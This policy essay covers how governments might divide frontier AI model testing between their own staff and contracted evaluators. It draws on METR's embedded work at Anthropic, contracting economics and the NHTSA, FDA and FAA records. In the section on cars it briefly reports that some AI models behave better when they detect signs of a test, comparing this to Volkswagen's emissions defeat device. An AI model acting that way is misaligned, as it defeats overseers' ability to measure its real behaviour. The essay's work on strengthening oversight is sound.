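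Since then, access at one company has improved greatly. In October 2026 Anthropic gave a METR team the employee-like access that it and OpenAI had promised evaluators the month before. The team has six people, with company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that evaluators in this position can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about its release and question the staff.

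The first results are encouraging. METR examined a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and a lot of other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR was able to disagree with Anthropic in public even though it has no power over the company. In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its main conclusions, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them.

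Embedded evaluators cost a government nothing, but it has no say over them. Anthropic chose METR, set the terms and could presumably end the arrangement. The company admits that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Government money would not change that unless a law came with it. Kalkar and colleagues suggest an arbitration authority that could order a company to hand over information. They also want testers to be able to report that the evidence was insufficient, so that a company can't pass by withholding it.

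Public auditors face the same obstacle, especially after a government has outsourced the work they are checking. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment insurance agency, which relied on outside developers to answer requests for data from its automated system. When the state's auditor general asked for that data, the agency failed to provide it completely or on time, which delayed the audits. A ministry that hires evaluators should insist on the full records, including the transcripts, so that it can answer questions after the contractor has gone.

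### One customer and too many friends

An evaluator that depends on a single government's contracts has a conflict of interest. It may hesitate to tell ministers that a model they like is dangerous, and one budget cut could close it. Having several customers would help, and the present evaluators are in some ways well placed for this because they already have money from donors, investors and companies. But donors can also lose interest, and money from developers makes evaluators dependent on the companies whose models they test.

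A common fund is supposed to solve both problems. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have an independent nonprofit run it, as the Meridian Institute did at first for the AI Safety Fund, with clear rules about who qualifies as an assessor. The hard part is keeping the fund full. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, and the board still needs Meta to add money. A compulsory fee, like the one American drug companies pay towards the review of their medicines, is steadier. Government and industry could also share the cost, as the US Environmental Protection Agency and carmakers do for the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. Neither funder can then easily shut down the institute alone.

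Social ties between evaluators and AI companies are harder to regulate than financial ones. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger SE Gyges argues that it isn't, because METR is too small, too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, since an accountant can't normally audit somebody they have lived with or dated. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly built system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its researchers worry that evaluators and developers know each other and think alike about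 which risks matter, so the whole field could miss the same risks.

METR's public disagreement with Anthropic suggests that these ties don't prevent criticism, though one mild disagreement is not much evidence. A government team would have this problem too. AISI recruited leaders from DeepMind in its first months, and anyone with the skills to test the best models is likely to have friends who build them. Rules can deal with the clearest cases. Kalkar and colleagues would bar people from evaluating a company in which they or their close relatives hold shares, and Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

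Funding people from outside the circle would probably help more. Kalkar and colleagues propose reserving part of their fund for new entrants and training, and want teams to include specialists in the places where people use AI, such as schools. A government can do this more easily with grants than by hiring. It could pay a hospital's statisticians or a university's chemists to test a model for six months without asking them to leave their jobs. Their colleagues and friends would mostly be other statisticians and chemists.

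## The case for dividing the work by type of test

A university's chemists can write good exam questions for a model, but few of them could use secret intelligence about a terrorist group to attack an unreleased model's safeguards. Some researchers therefore think that governments should decide test by test whether to use their own testers or outside evaluators. Economists' best-known answer to when a government should do a job itself and when it should hire somebody depends on how much the government can write into a contract.

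### What a contract leaves out

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) compares a government that employs people to provide a service with one that hires a company. If contracts could cover everything, the choice wouldn't matter, because the government could write down what it wanted and get it from either. But a prison contract, for example, can set the number of meals but can't describe every situation in which a guard may use force. Economists call such a contract incomplete. The paper's model is about who decides what the contract leaves out.

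In the model, a manager can put effort *e* into cutting costs and effort *i* into improving the service. Cutting costs saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e) without breaking the contract. Improving the service adds β(i) to its value after paying for the improvement.

A contractor can cut costs without asking anyone, and it keeps the savings. To earn more for a better service, it has to bargain with the government, and Hart and colleagues assume that the two split the gain equally. An employee needs permission for both kinds of change and has to share the gains from both. The government may also be able to replace the employee and go on using part of the idea, which would leave the employee with even less. So the people involved want different things:

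- The public does best if the manager maximises c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i.
- A contractor maximises c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i.
- An employee maximises ½λ[c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i, where λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the gains that the government would lose by replacing that person.

A contractor ignores the loss of quality and so cuts costs too far. An employee takes that loss into account, because the government would refuse a cut that did more harm than good. But the employee gets at most half the value of any good idea, and so has little reason to look for savings or improvements. Hart and colleagues conclude that a contractor will always be cheaper, while quality could be better or worse. The government should do the job itself when cutting costs does a lot of damage, provided that improvements matter little or that its employees have nearly as much reason as a contractor to look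 for them.

They would hire companies to collect rubbish, since a badly trained collector does little harm, and to make weapons, since the government can require a weapon to meet performance targets. They would keep prisons public, though their evidence on prisons is thin. Over 15 months a private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, compared with 21 and 51 at two state prisons, though the state thought differences in reporting might explain some of the gap. In New Jersey a company called ESMOR ran a detention centre for the immigration service. Its contract specified the types of worker it had to hire, but it hired guards who had previously guarded goods in warehouses. When a riot broke out in 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

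Paying for an AI evaluation is more like paying for a prison than for a missile. An army can fire a missile and see whether it hits, but a ministry can't easily tell a careful report from a careless one, as Kettl's example of the background checks showed. Competition between evaluators, which the formal model leaves out, wouldn't solve this by itself. Hart and colleagues expect competition to work well for schools, because parents can judge them, and less well for hospitals, because patients often can't tell when a hospital has skimped on their care. A ministry with no testers of its own has the same trouble judging evaluators.

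### An invented example

Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and finding it before release is worth 200 to the public. A tester who does full elicitation finds it with probability 0.8, so the test is worth 160 on average. A tester who skimps, by trying fewer prompts or giving the model fewer tools, finds it with probability 0.5, so the test is worth 100. Skimping saves 20 but reduces the test's average value to the public by 60.

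Suppose a contractor can do the full test for 40 and a skimped one for 20. A government team needs 50 for the full test, because its staff have less reason to look for savings. If the reports from the full and skimped tests would look the same, the contractor skimps and keeps the 20 it saves.

| Who tests | Average value of the test | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government team, full elicitation | 160 | 50 | 110 |
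| Contractor, skimping | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Contractor, full elicitation under a protocol | 160 | 40 | 120 |

The table leaves out the contractor's fee because it only moves money from the government to the contractor. Without a protocol, the government does better using its own staff (110) than a contractor (80).

Now suppose that the government writes a protocol that fixes how to run and score the test. The contractor must allow 50 million tokens for each task, make ten attempts at each, use a fixed list of tools and hand over every transcript. It gets no fee if the transcripts show that it did less. Skimping still saves the contractor 20, but it would now lose a fee of at least 40, so it does the full test. The net gain from contracting rises to 120, which is 10 more than the government would get by using its own team. If officials spend more than 10 on reading the transcripts, the government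 should use its own team instead.

The answer also depends on how likely a model is to have the dangerous ability. If only one model in four has it, the full test is worth 40 on average and the skimped one 25. After costs, the contractor's full test gains nothing, the government's loses 10, and the skimped test gains 5. A sensible buyer would then openly ask for the skimped test. AISI's plan to start with a light test and go further only after a worrying result follows the same logic.

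Hart and colleagues assume in their basic model that cutting costs never does more harm than it saves, though they add that the opposite case is easy to analyse. In the example, the harm is three times the saving, so the argument for employees is stronger than in their paper.

A protocol works only for the parts of a test that somebody can count or read. Anyone can count tokens and attempts, but a contractor could spend all 50 million tokens on a lazy prompt, and only an experienced tester would notice. Somebody also has to enforce the contract. ESMOR broke its promise to train its guards, and the immigration service did not do all it could to enforce it.

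The model also overstates the risk of poor work by contractors and understates it for officials. Nonprofits such as METR have no owners to pay, so they have less reason than a company to skimp, although they could still spend the savings on a project they like better. A government team can do hurried work, with no financial gain, if a developer gives it too little time. The assumption that officials cost more is also hard to check. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Agencies* (2026) reports finding no studies from the past five years of the competitions that American agencies once held to compare the cost of employees and contractors. Congress has blocked new competitions since 2009.

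### What regulators do in nine industries

Stein and colleagues looked at how regulators already divide the work in nine cases, to find out when public bodies take a large part in the checking. Eight of the cases are American: civil aircraft, medical software, company accounts, credit ratings of securities, radio devices, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the European Union's audits of large online platforms. The main explanation they give is what they call criticality. It has four parts, and they needed a measurable proxy for each.

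| Part of criticality | What they measured |
|---|---|
| Potential harm to outsiders | Likelihood and impact of the closest event in Britain's National Risk Register |
| Uncertainty about the risk | Length of the relevant international standards, and the share still in draft |
| Cost of checking | How invasive the check is, from a review of documents to experiments in real use |
| Sensitivity of the information | How strictly the government restricts access to it |

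They rated each industry high, medium or low on every part, and also rated how concentrated its market is, how scarce the necessary skills are and how much news coverage its risks get. They found that public bodies do more of the checking where criticality is high and a few companies dominate, most clearly in nuclear cybersecurity and aviation. Private firms do most of the checking in accounting and radio devices, where there are many more things to check and less potential harm.

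From this they derive a rule with three steps:

1. Judge how critical the check is. If it is highly critical, a public body or a firm that the public body appoints should do it. A firm that the company picks for itself is acceptable only if people understand the risk well and the check follows a standard procedure.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them quickly. If there are many checks to do and little sensitive information in them, use private firms.
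3. Match the check to the testers whose strengths it needs.

For AI, the division depends largely on how deeply the tester has to examine the model. In a black-box test, the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. In a white-box test, the tester also studies its inner workings, and grey-box tests lie in between. Stein and colleagues want public bodies to take a direct part in grey-box and white-box tests of risks to national security. They think private firms under public oversight could run benchmarks and many other black-box tests more efficiently. They think the same of reviews of how a company manages its risks and most checks of its security, because auditors in other industries already do similar work.

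Their estimate that a large country may need hundreds of public auditors comes from the same industries. For each industry, they divided the number of officials who do the checking by revenue, then multiplied by $25 billion, their figure for American generative AI in 2024. This gave 100 to 200 people based on medical devices, 600 to 900 based on aviation, and 1,250 to 2,000 based on nuclear cybersecurity. The nuclear figure was scaled up from about 40 actual officials, so a small error in that count would become a much larger one in the estimate. The AI industry has also grown a great deal since 2024, so the same calculation would now give a much higher number even if there were no more to test.

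A second estimate is more useful for dividing the work. Stein and colleagues asked 11 specialists from developers, regulators, universities and nonprofits how many people each kind of check would need in the near future if the risks proved serious. Running an automated benchmark would take one to three people for a week. Reviewing a company's risk management would take one or two people for up to a month. Expert attacks on a model and studies of how people use one would each take 10 to 100 people for a month. The survey was small, but the gap between three people and a hundred is large enough to matter even if the estimates are far off. A small government team could run many benchmarks, but a single large study would occupy most of its staff.

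The criticality ratings are less reliable. Nothing in the National Risk Register resembles a fault in medical software, so the researchers used an accident involving dangerous goods instead. They gave radio devices the top rating for sensitive information because of export controls, although their argument treats them as an example of low sensitivity. When they averaged all their ratings on a scale from 1 to 3, accounting and radio devices scored lowest at 1.43 and nuclear cybersecurity highest at 2.66. AI's score ranged from 1.7 to 2.86, which could place it below power grids or above nuclear cybersecurity, so a government can't use the score to decide how closely to involve itself. The recommendation for AI depends instead on a judgement that its risks are serious and poorly understood, which Stein and colleagues ask policymakers to make for themselves.

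A deeper problem with learning from existing regulators is that they may have divided the work badly. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that politics and history also shaped these arrangements, and they assume, without measuring it, that an arrangement works well when the testers' strengths fit the risk. A rule drawn from nine regulators would repeat any mistakes they made as well as their good decisions. The track record of contracted tests of aircraft, drugs and cars is better evidence than any ranking.

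### Who should write the test

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, adapt this scheme to a narrower question. They leave aside who runs a test and ask who should create it, which includes deciding what could go wrong, writing the tasks and working out how to draw the ability out of the model. Their memo came out of a workshop, and its long list of contributors includes people from AISI, Apollo Research and SecureBio, as well as Stein. They describe four approaches:

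| Who creates the test | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Secure, independent, can use classified information | Expensive, and does nothing to build up outside evaluators |
| Institute with contracted experts | Adds specialist skills, and officials can still supervise | Expensive, and takes time to coordinate |
| Outside groups with grants | Several teams can repeat each other's work and try unusual ideas | Less supervision and less accountability to the public |
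| The AI company | Expert and cheap | Conflict of interest, and less supervision |

Under the fourth approach, a developer would write tests for its own models, either voluntarily or because a law required it. Thurnherr and colleagues would allow this where a government can easily check that the test works. A company can't gain much by writing a weak test if officials would quickly spot the weakness.

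The paper's summary lists nine criteria, but the text numbers only eight. Four concern the risk: the expertise it requires, the sensitivity of the information, the urgency, and whether the people writing the test want to prevent the harm as much as the public does. The other four concern the method: how much access to the model it needs, its cost, the technical skills involved, and how easily a government could verify the result.

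A government would apply the criteria in two rounds. It would first rule out any group that can't do the job, for example because it lacks money, clearance or access. Among the remaining groups that are independent enough for the risk in question, it would then pick the one that can produce a good test fastest. If a capable group has the wrong motives, the government should ask how soon it would notice that the group's test didn't work.

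They warn governments not to exaggerate the need for security clearances, since much of the work on biological risk involves ordinary laboratory skills, such as finding out why an experiment failed. They also argue that a company planning to publish a model's weights should give testers deeper access than usual, because criminals will be able to retrain the model too. If a danger is close and no test for it exists, they think speed should count for more than the other criteria. Stein and colleagues' rule does not account for urgency, which is a weakness when new models appear every few weeks.

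### Four tests, sorted twice

The two schemes are easier to compare on particular tests, so the table covers four: a public benchmark, a simulated cyberattack, a study of whether a model makes novices better at biology, and a review of a company's risk procedures. Its second column applies Hart and colleagues' question of whether the buyer would notice skimping.

| Test | Would a buyer notice skimping? | Who should run it (Stein and colleagues) | Who should create it (Thurnherr and colleagues) |
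|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | Yes, by running it again | Private testers under public oversight | Almost anyone, including the developer |
| Simulated cyberattack | Partly | A public body, or testers it appoints | Several outside groups with public money, and perhaps developers |
| Novice biology study | Mostly, if the design is fixed in advance | A public body, or testers it appoints | Several outside groups with public money, and perhaps developers |
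| Review of risk procedures | Only on paper | Private auditors under public oversight | Not covered, since it isn't a test of a model |

Stein and colleagues describe broad types of test, and Thurnherr and colleagues work through only some examples, so a few of these entries apply their criteria to tests that neither paper discusses specifically.

Both schemes leave public benchmarks to outsiders. The questions and scoring are open, the tests need only ordinary access to the model, and a sceptical official can repeat them for the price of the computing. A government should probably spend very little staff time on them beyond occasional checks.

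Reviewing risk procedures is probably harder than it looks, judging by prison accreditation. The American Correctional Association accredits prisons using 463 standards, most of which require a written policy on some matter but don't specify what the policy should be. A reviewer could check a developer's emergency plan in the same way, confirming that it exists and that the right people signed it, without finding out whether anyone follows it. Private auditors can do the review, as Stein and colleagues suggest, but a government that hires them should ask for interviews and records of past decisions, not just a check of the written procedures.

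The schemes seem to disagree on the other two tests. Stein and colleagues would put a public body, or testers it appoints, in charge of a simulated cyberattack, because testers have to build elaborate tools around the model and the results could help a criminal. Thurnherr and colleagues would pay several outside groups to create a black-box test of the same danger. They would do the same for a study of novices working with public information about biology.

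Part of this disagreement is only apparent, since a nonprofit could write a simulated attack and officials could run it. But Thurnherr and colleagues admit that creating a test and running it can be hard to separate. To draw out a model's hacking skills, testers try something, watch the model fail, change the tools and try again. Most of the creative work is then done on the particular model being tested, and whoever does it needs the same access as the person who runs the final test. Splitting the work could lose the essential knowledge testers gain this way. This problem doesn't arise with a fixed set of questions.

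The rest of the disagreement is about how to respond to uncertainty. Stein and colleagues treat it as a reason for public bodies to take control, as they do in nuclear power. Thurnherr and colleagues note that a model could help with biological weapons in many ways, not all of them known, and that few people are good at writing tests for this. They conclude that several groups should try. Stein and Trager worked on both papers, so the split is not between rival camps.

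Hart and colleagues' model explains why using employees and using contractors are both plausible choices. When nobody is sure what a good test looks like, a contract can specify very little about quality, which favours employees. But a better idea for a test is also worth more then, which favours contractors, because they have stronger reasons to find one. The model gives no general answer when both effects are large, and Hart and colleagues reach much the same conclusion about schools and health care.

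The case for using outside evaluators is probably stronger for the biology study, because a contract can fix the number of volunteers, how they are divided into groups, how long they work and what counts as success, and a second team can repeat the study. AISI has run such a study, and so has Scale AI with its partners, which suggests that either kind of tester can do it. For the simulated attack, it is probably best for outsiders to build many of the simulations and for a government team to do the final elicitation on unreleased models, because a buyer can't see how well the elicitation was done.

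This division works only if outside evaluators have access to the models. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that government institutes negotiate access for the groups they fund. The evaluators would then depend less on developers' goodwill, and officials would see the contracts. But an institute that can't secure access for itself, as AISI recently couldn't, is poorly placed to negotiate it for others.

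### Who answers for a shared test

The obvious objection is that mixed systems blur responsibility. Suppose a nonprofit writes a hacking test, a company runs it and a ministry reads the scores. A month after the model's release, criminals use it to shut down a hospital. The nonprofit blames the company for failing to draw out the model's full abilities, the company blames the test, and the ministry says it relied on both. If one team had done all the work, it would at least be clear whom to ask.

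This is a good objection to splitting a single test into steps, but a weaker one to giving whole tests to different bodies. If a government team runs the simulated attacks from start to finish and a university runs the biology study, each can answer for its own work. The government still has to answer for which tests were chosen and which were left out.

A 2009 US presidential memorandum made the same complaint about contractors in general, saying that the line between government and commercial work had become blurred and that contractors might be doing jobs that belonged to officials. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy responded with *Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011). It uses the definition in a 1998 law, under which a function is "inherently governmental" if it is "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform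 it. Of the more than 30,000 people who commented on the draft, about 30,000 sent the same form letter asking the government to outsource less, and about 240 sent another warning it not to neglect the private sector.

The purchasing rules in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *7.503 Policy* forbid agencies to contract out such functions. For example, only officials may decide an agency's policy, approve federal licences and inspections, or accept and reject a contractor's work. Contractors may generally carry out inspections, evaluate other contractors and analyse policy options for officials. The government proposed a plain-language rewrite of these rules in June 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026). The text in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *FAR Overhaul* keeps the ban and nearly all the examples.

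Under these rules, CAISI could pay a company to write an AI test, run it and recommend a conclusion, but an official would have to decide what the government does about the result. This is close to Stein and colleagues' division between collecting evidence and judging it, except that a contractor may do some of the judging as long as an official makes the decision. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy also advises agencies to classify individual activities rather than whole functions, since one function can include both work that contractors may do and work reserved for officials. That makes it easier to use contractors, but it also means several bodies work on the same test, as in the hospital example.

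The rule covers contracts for services, so it doesn't directly govern a cooperative research agreement like the one behind DualChem. It also doesn't apply to a tester that the developer hires. Under a licensing law, the government could therefore let private firms make some judgements that it could not hire them to make.

A more serious weakness is that, without Kettl's smart buyer inside the agency, an official's approval is only a formality. The rules are meant to prevent this. Before an agency advertises a contract, it must confirm in writing that the work isn't inherently governmental, paying attention to how far the contractor's work would limit officials' discretion. For functions critical to its mission, it must also employ enough people with the training and experience to understand what it needs and supervise the contractors. But the 2011 policy lets each agency judge case by case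 how many people are enough, so an agency with a dozen staff could decide that a dozen will do.

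## Contracted testing in cars, drugs and aircraft

American regulators of cars, drugs and aircraft have left most testing to others for decades, so their record is a good guide to what officials still have to do themselves. Car makers certify their own cars, drug companies pay for the trials of their own drugs, and Boeing employees sign approvals on the government's behalf. The Federation of American Scientists therefore overstates the contrast with AI when it argues that nobody would accept a car maker's own word on safety, whereas claims about AI safety rest on tests that developers run themselves or buy from a vendor they chose. The real difference is in the checks on the manufacturer's tests, which are much stronger in some industries than in others.

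The three agencies are the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

| | Cars (NHTSA) | Drugs (FDA) | Aircraft (FAA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the test? | The agency | The manufacturer, but the agency can object | The manufacturer proposes it and the agency accepts it |
| Who picks the tester? | The agency | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, largely from its own staff |
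| Who pays? | Taxpayers | The manufacturer | The manufacturer |
| Who re-checks? | Agency engineers, who review the laboratory's report | Agency scientists, who reanalyse the data and inspect some sites | Agency engineers, for the parts they keep |
| What can the agency do after a failure? | Seek a recall or fines | Refuse approval, bar people from the industry | Refuse certification, take back delegated powers |

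### Cars

A new car needs no government safety approval in the United States. The maker certifies that the car meets the federal safety standards, which set minimum requirements for features such as brakes, seat belts and roof strength. NHTSA then tests a sample of cars to check compliance, as it has done since 1968. NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, a 2013 description of its compliance office, says that contractors carry out all of these tests.

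For each standard, the office writes a laboratory test procedure with step-by-step instructions, check sheets and a report format, so that different laboratories test in the same way. NHTSA lists an engineer for each procedure. Laboratories may use their own techniques only with the agency's approval. The procedure for tyres and rims, for example, requires a contractor to get NHTSA's written approval of its in-house version before testing starts. Many of the contractors are specialists. NHTSA's *Compliance Test Laboratories* lists one firm that tests brake fluid and another that tests motorcycle helmets.

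Car makers can read the procedures too, and could design a car to pass the test and do little more. NHTSA guards against this by keeping the procedures separate from the legal standards. A procedure may leave out some of a standard's requirements or use milder conditions, so a car that passes every step can still violate the standard. The agency can also change a procedure without notice.

NHTSA also chooses which vehicles go to the laboratory. It buys them from ordinary dealers, after asking for competing bids, so the manufacturer can't send a specially prepared car. It picks equipment at random from factories, warehouses and shops.

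When a car appears to fail, the maker gets a chance to attack the measurement before anybody accuses it of breaking the law:

1. The maker may review the test procedure, the calibration of the instruments and the detailed results. It may also examine the failed car and question the laboratory's staff.
2. A NHTSA engineer analyses the data and judges whether they strongly indicate a breach of the standard.
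3. The director of the compliance office closes the case or continues it. If it continues, the agency may write to the maker to say that a recall seems to be needed.
4. If the maker announces no recall, a senior official can make an initial decision against it and pass the case to the agency's lawyers. After a public hearing, the head of the agency can make a final decision.

The laboratory supplies evidence but does not decide the outcome. AI developers and their testers have no comparable procedure. A developer that thinks a government team ran a test badly can complain in private or refuse to hand over its next model.

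NHTSA also runs the five-star safety ratings that car buyers see, which cover more than the legal minimum. They are part of its New Car Assessment Program, which began crash-testing cars for consumers in 1978. For model year 2026, NHTSA chose 38 models to crash. Manufacturers make about 600 models a year for the American market, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, so the agency crashes about 6% of them. But it favours models that will sell well or have changed, and a rating carries over while the design stays the same. In the previous year, 37 new tests and the older results covered about 87% of the new cars on sale, according to NHTSA.

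Testing on this scale is cheap. NHTSA's *FY 2026 Budget Estimates* (2025) put the 2025 budget at $6.5 million for the ratings and $12.5 million for compliance, which includes checks on imports. The ratings cost very roughly $175,000 for each model rated, and the two programmes together cost about a fifth of AISI's planned budget for 2025–26. But the account that pays for vehicle safety also had $99 million for salaries and benefits, about five times as much as the two programmes. Most of that doesn't pay for supervising contractors, because the staff also write standards, do research and manage recalls. Still, the ratio is a reason to doubt that contracting will make technical staff unnecessary.

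For features that help drivers avoid a crash, such as automatic braking, NHTSA has used a cheaper method. It told car makers in its *Request Letter* that it would recommend vehicles based on test data the makers submitted. It then verifies the data for a few models, and it listed 10 for these checks in 2026. A government could treat public AI benchmarks the same way, by accepting developers' scores and rerunning a few at random. This deters cheating only if a developer stands to lose more from a false score than it gains.

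Fixed tests also become less useful over time. GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2005), a report by Congress's audit office, found that most cars now earned four or five stars. The ratings had made cars safer, but buyers could no longer see much difference between them, and manufacturers had little reason to improve further. Updating a protocol takes time, partly because everyone affected wants to see the new version first. NHTSA (2025) postponed its latest changes, including tests of how badly a car injures pedestrians, from model year 2026 to 2027 after car makers complained that it hadn't published the test procedures. A one-year delay matters little for cars, but several generations of AI models can appear in that time.

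Publishing a test can also allow products to detect it. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect laboratory tests and cut their emissions during them. Researchers at West Virginia University had found higher emissions when they drove the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. AI testers face a similar problem, though nobody planned it, because some models behave better when they detect signs of a test. Testers need to check how models behave in ordinary use, which is hard to specify in a protocol.

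Some of the laboratories also have divided loyalties. Calspan's *FMVSS Testing* describes the company as an official NHTSA laboratory, and its *You've got a 4-star safety rating, now what?* encourages car makers to seek an optional retest after improving a car. The maker must first give NHTSA evidence of the improvement. The conflict is milder than in AI because, in the normal programme, the government picks the car and hires the laboratory. Europe's main rating body relies more on industry money. Under Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Specification, Sponsorship, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025), a manufacturer that nominates a model agrees to pay for the tests and for publishing the result. It can't cancel the agreement and may still be billed for work done if it withdraws, so paying doesn't give it an easy way to suppress a bad rating.

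The weakest part of the American system is the review of contractors' work. In 2021 the Department of Transportation's internal watchdog (OIG) found that the compliance office had no documented procedures or training for reviewing contractors' test reports and had not put guidance for its investigations into effect. NHTSA agreed to fix these problems but has since lost many of the people who would do so. NHTSA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* show staff falling from 782 in 2025 to 590 in 2026, and enforcement money falling from $19.3 million to $15.7 million. A further drop to 544 staff, requested for 2027, mostly reflects a transfer of support staff to a shared office.

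Test protocols also miss problems that nobody foresaw when writing them, so NHTSA has a separate office for defects. It receives about 80,000 complaints a year from the public, and it opened 98 investigations in 2023 and 2024. In its 2026 budget request, the agency proposed cutting compliance testing to $8.5 million and raising spending on defects from $6.6 million to $10 million. It does much of the technical work on defects at its own research and test centre, with help from contractors. NHTSA therefore contracts out the tests it can specify in advance and keeps a laboratory to investigate unexpected defects. This is close to the division that seemed best for AI, in which outsiders run fixed question sets and a government team does the elicitation.

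### Drugs

The FDA leaves far more to industry than NHTSA does. A company that wants to test a new drug on people writes the protocol and sends it to the FDA, which has 30 days to stop the trial before it begins. The company then pays doctors and hospitals to run it, often through a contract research organisation, a firm that manages studies for hire. When the company applies for approval, it pays a fee of more than $4 million and submits data on individual patients. FDA scientists then redo the main analyses.

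The company picks and pays the tester, an arrangement that produced false pollution readings in Gujarat. It works better for drugs, probably because the company can't sell a drug until the FDA approves it, and because the agency has thousands of staff, many of whom can tell a good trial from a bad one. The company has to convince sceptical reviewers, so a sloppy trial mostly hurts the company that paid for it.

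The system depends on the data being real, and for years the FDA simply trusted that they were. In the early 1970s, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, in Illinois, was one of the largest toxicology laboratories in the United States. Companies hired it to test drugs, pesticides and household chemicals on animals. In 1976 FDA investigators looked into its rat study of naproxen, a painkiller, and the investigation soon expanded. Staff had replaced dead animals without recording it and invented results for tests they never ran. Regulators then had to recheck many products already on sale, and the Environmental Protection Agency found most of the pesticide studies it reviewed invalid. In 1983 a jury convicted three former managers of fraud.

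The FDA responded with rules on good laboratory practice, issued in 1978. Each animal or laboratory study that supports an application needs a written protocol and one named scientist responsible for the whole study. The laboratory must have a quality assurance unit whose members take no part in the studies they check. It must also keep the raw data and specimens, and let FDA inspectors in. If the FDA finds serious violations, it can disqualify the laboratory, and the laboratory's studies then no longer count in support of applications.

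These rules make fraud easier to find, but they haven't ended it. In September 2021 the FDA told drug companies that it would not accept studies by two Indian research firms, Synchron Research Services and Panexcell Clinical Lab. After inspecting the firms and analysing the data in several applications, it had concluded that the firms had created false data. They had tested whether generic drugs reach the bloodstream in the same way as the originals, and companies that had relied on their work had to repeat the studies elsewhere.

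Inspection alone would rarely have caught them. A 2007 report by the inspector general of the US health department estimated that the FDA had inspected about 1% of clinical trial sites between 2000 and 2005. Reading the raw data is therefore the main defence, and AI evaluation could copy it cheaply. The raw data would be transcripts of everything a model did in a test, which a buyer could check for missing or suspiciously similar runs. The buyer could also give the model some of the same tasks again. Many AI tests can be rerun overnight, whereas the FDA can't repeat a trial on 3,000 patients to settle a doubt.

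The FDA can refuse to approve a drug, but most governments have no similar power over AI models. If a tester hired by an AI developer submits an inadequate report, the British government can publish a critical comment, but the developer can still release the model.

### Aircraft

The FAA must certify a new type of airliner before an airline can carry passengers in it. The manufacturer proposes a plan of tests and analyses, the FAA accepts the plan, and officials then decide which parts to examine themselves. For much of the rest, the FAA authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to approve work on its behalf. The FAA has delegated work to private individuals for most of its history, and in 2005 it created the current system, in which a company runs a whole unit of people authorised to do this work. Stein and colleagues rate aviation as an industry where public bodies take a large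 part in every step, but that is only partly true because the FAA delegates many of the approvals to company employees.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In each case, software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. The FAA convened a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, which reported in October 2019. The panel thought that extensive delegation to manufacturers need not harm safety if the FAA stays closely enough involved. But it found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to independently assess Boeing's plans for certifying it.

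Part of the reason was that MCAS changed while the FAA was certifying the aircraft. Boeing gave the software about four times as much control over the tail as it had at first, and many of the FAA's certification engineers did not know. Testing one version of a product does not count as testing a different version that goes on sale. AISI had a milder form of this problem when it could not verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5.

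A House of Representatives committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees with delegated authority knew about this but did not tell the FAA. Boeing paid and promoted its delegated employees and provided their desks. In a survey the company ran in 2016, 39% of those who answered said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

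The FAA office in charge of Boeing had about 45 people to oversee some 1,500 delegated employees. The international panel urged the FAA to check whether the office had enough experienced specialists. Kettl described the risk of losing this expertise in agencies that rely too heavily on contractors. Engineers learn how an aircraft can fail by working through its certification, and if most of that work happens at the manufacturer, the agency's own engineers learn less. The agency may not notice the lost expertise until it needs to challenge a manufacturer.

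Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It kept delegation but made several changes:

- The FAA now approves the members of a manufacturer's delegated unit individually.
- Managers who interfere with those employees' work for the FAA can face fines.
- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that moves the flight controls without a command from the pilot.
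- The FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of a critical design feature.

The act also created an expert panel to study safety culture at companies with delegated powers. In February 2024 the panel reported that Boeing had reorganised the unit that used these powers, which reduced managers' opportunities to retaliate against its members but did not remove them. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight because of poor work in the factory.

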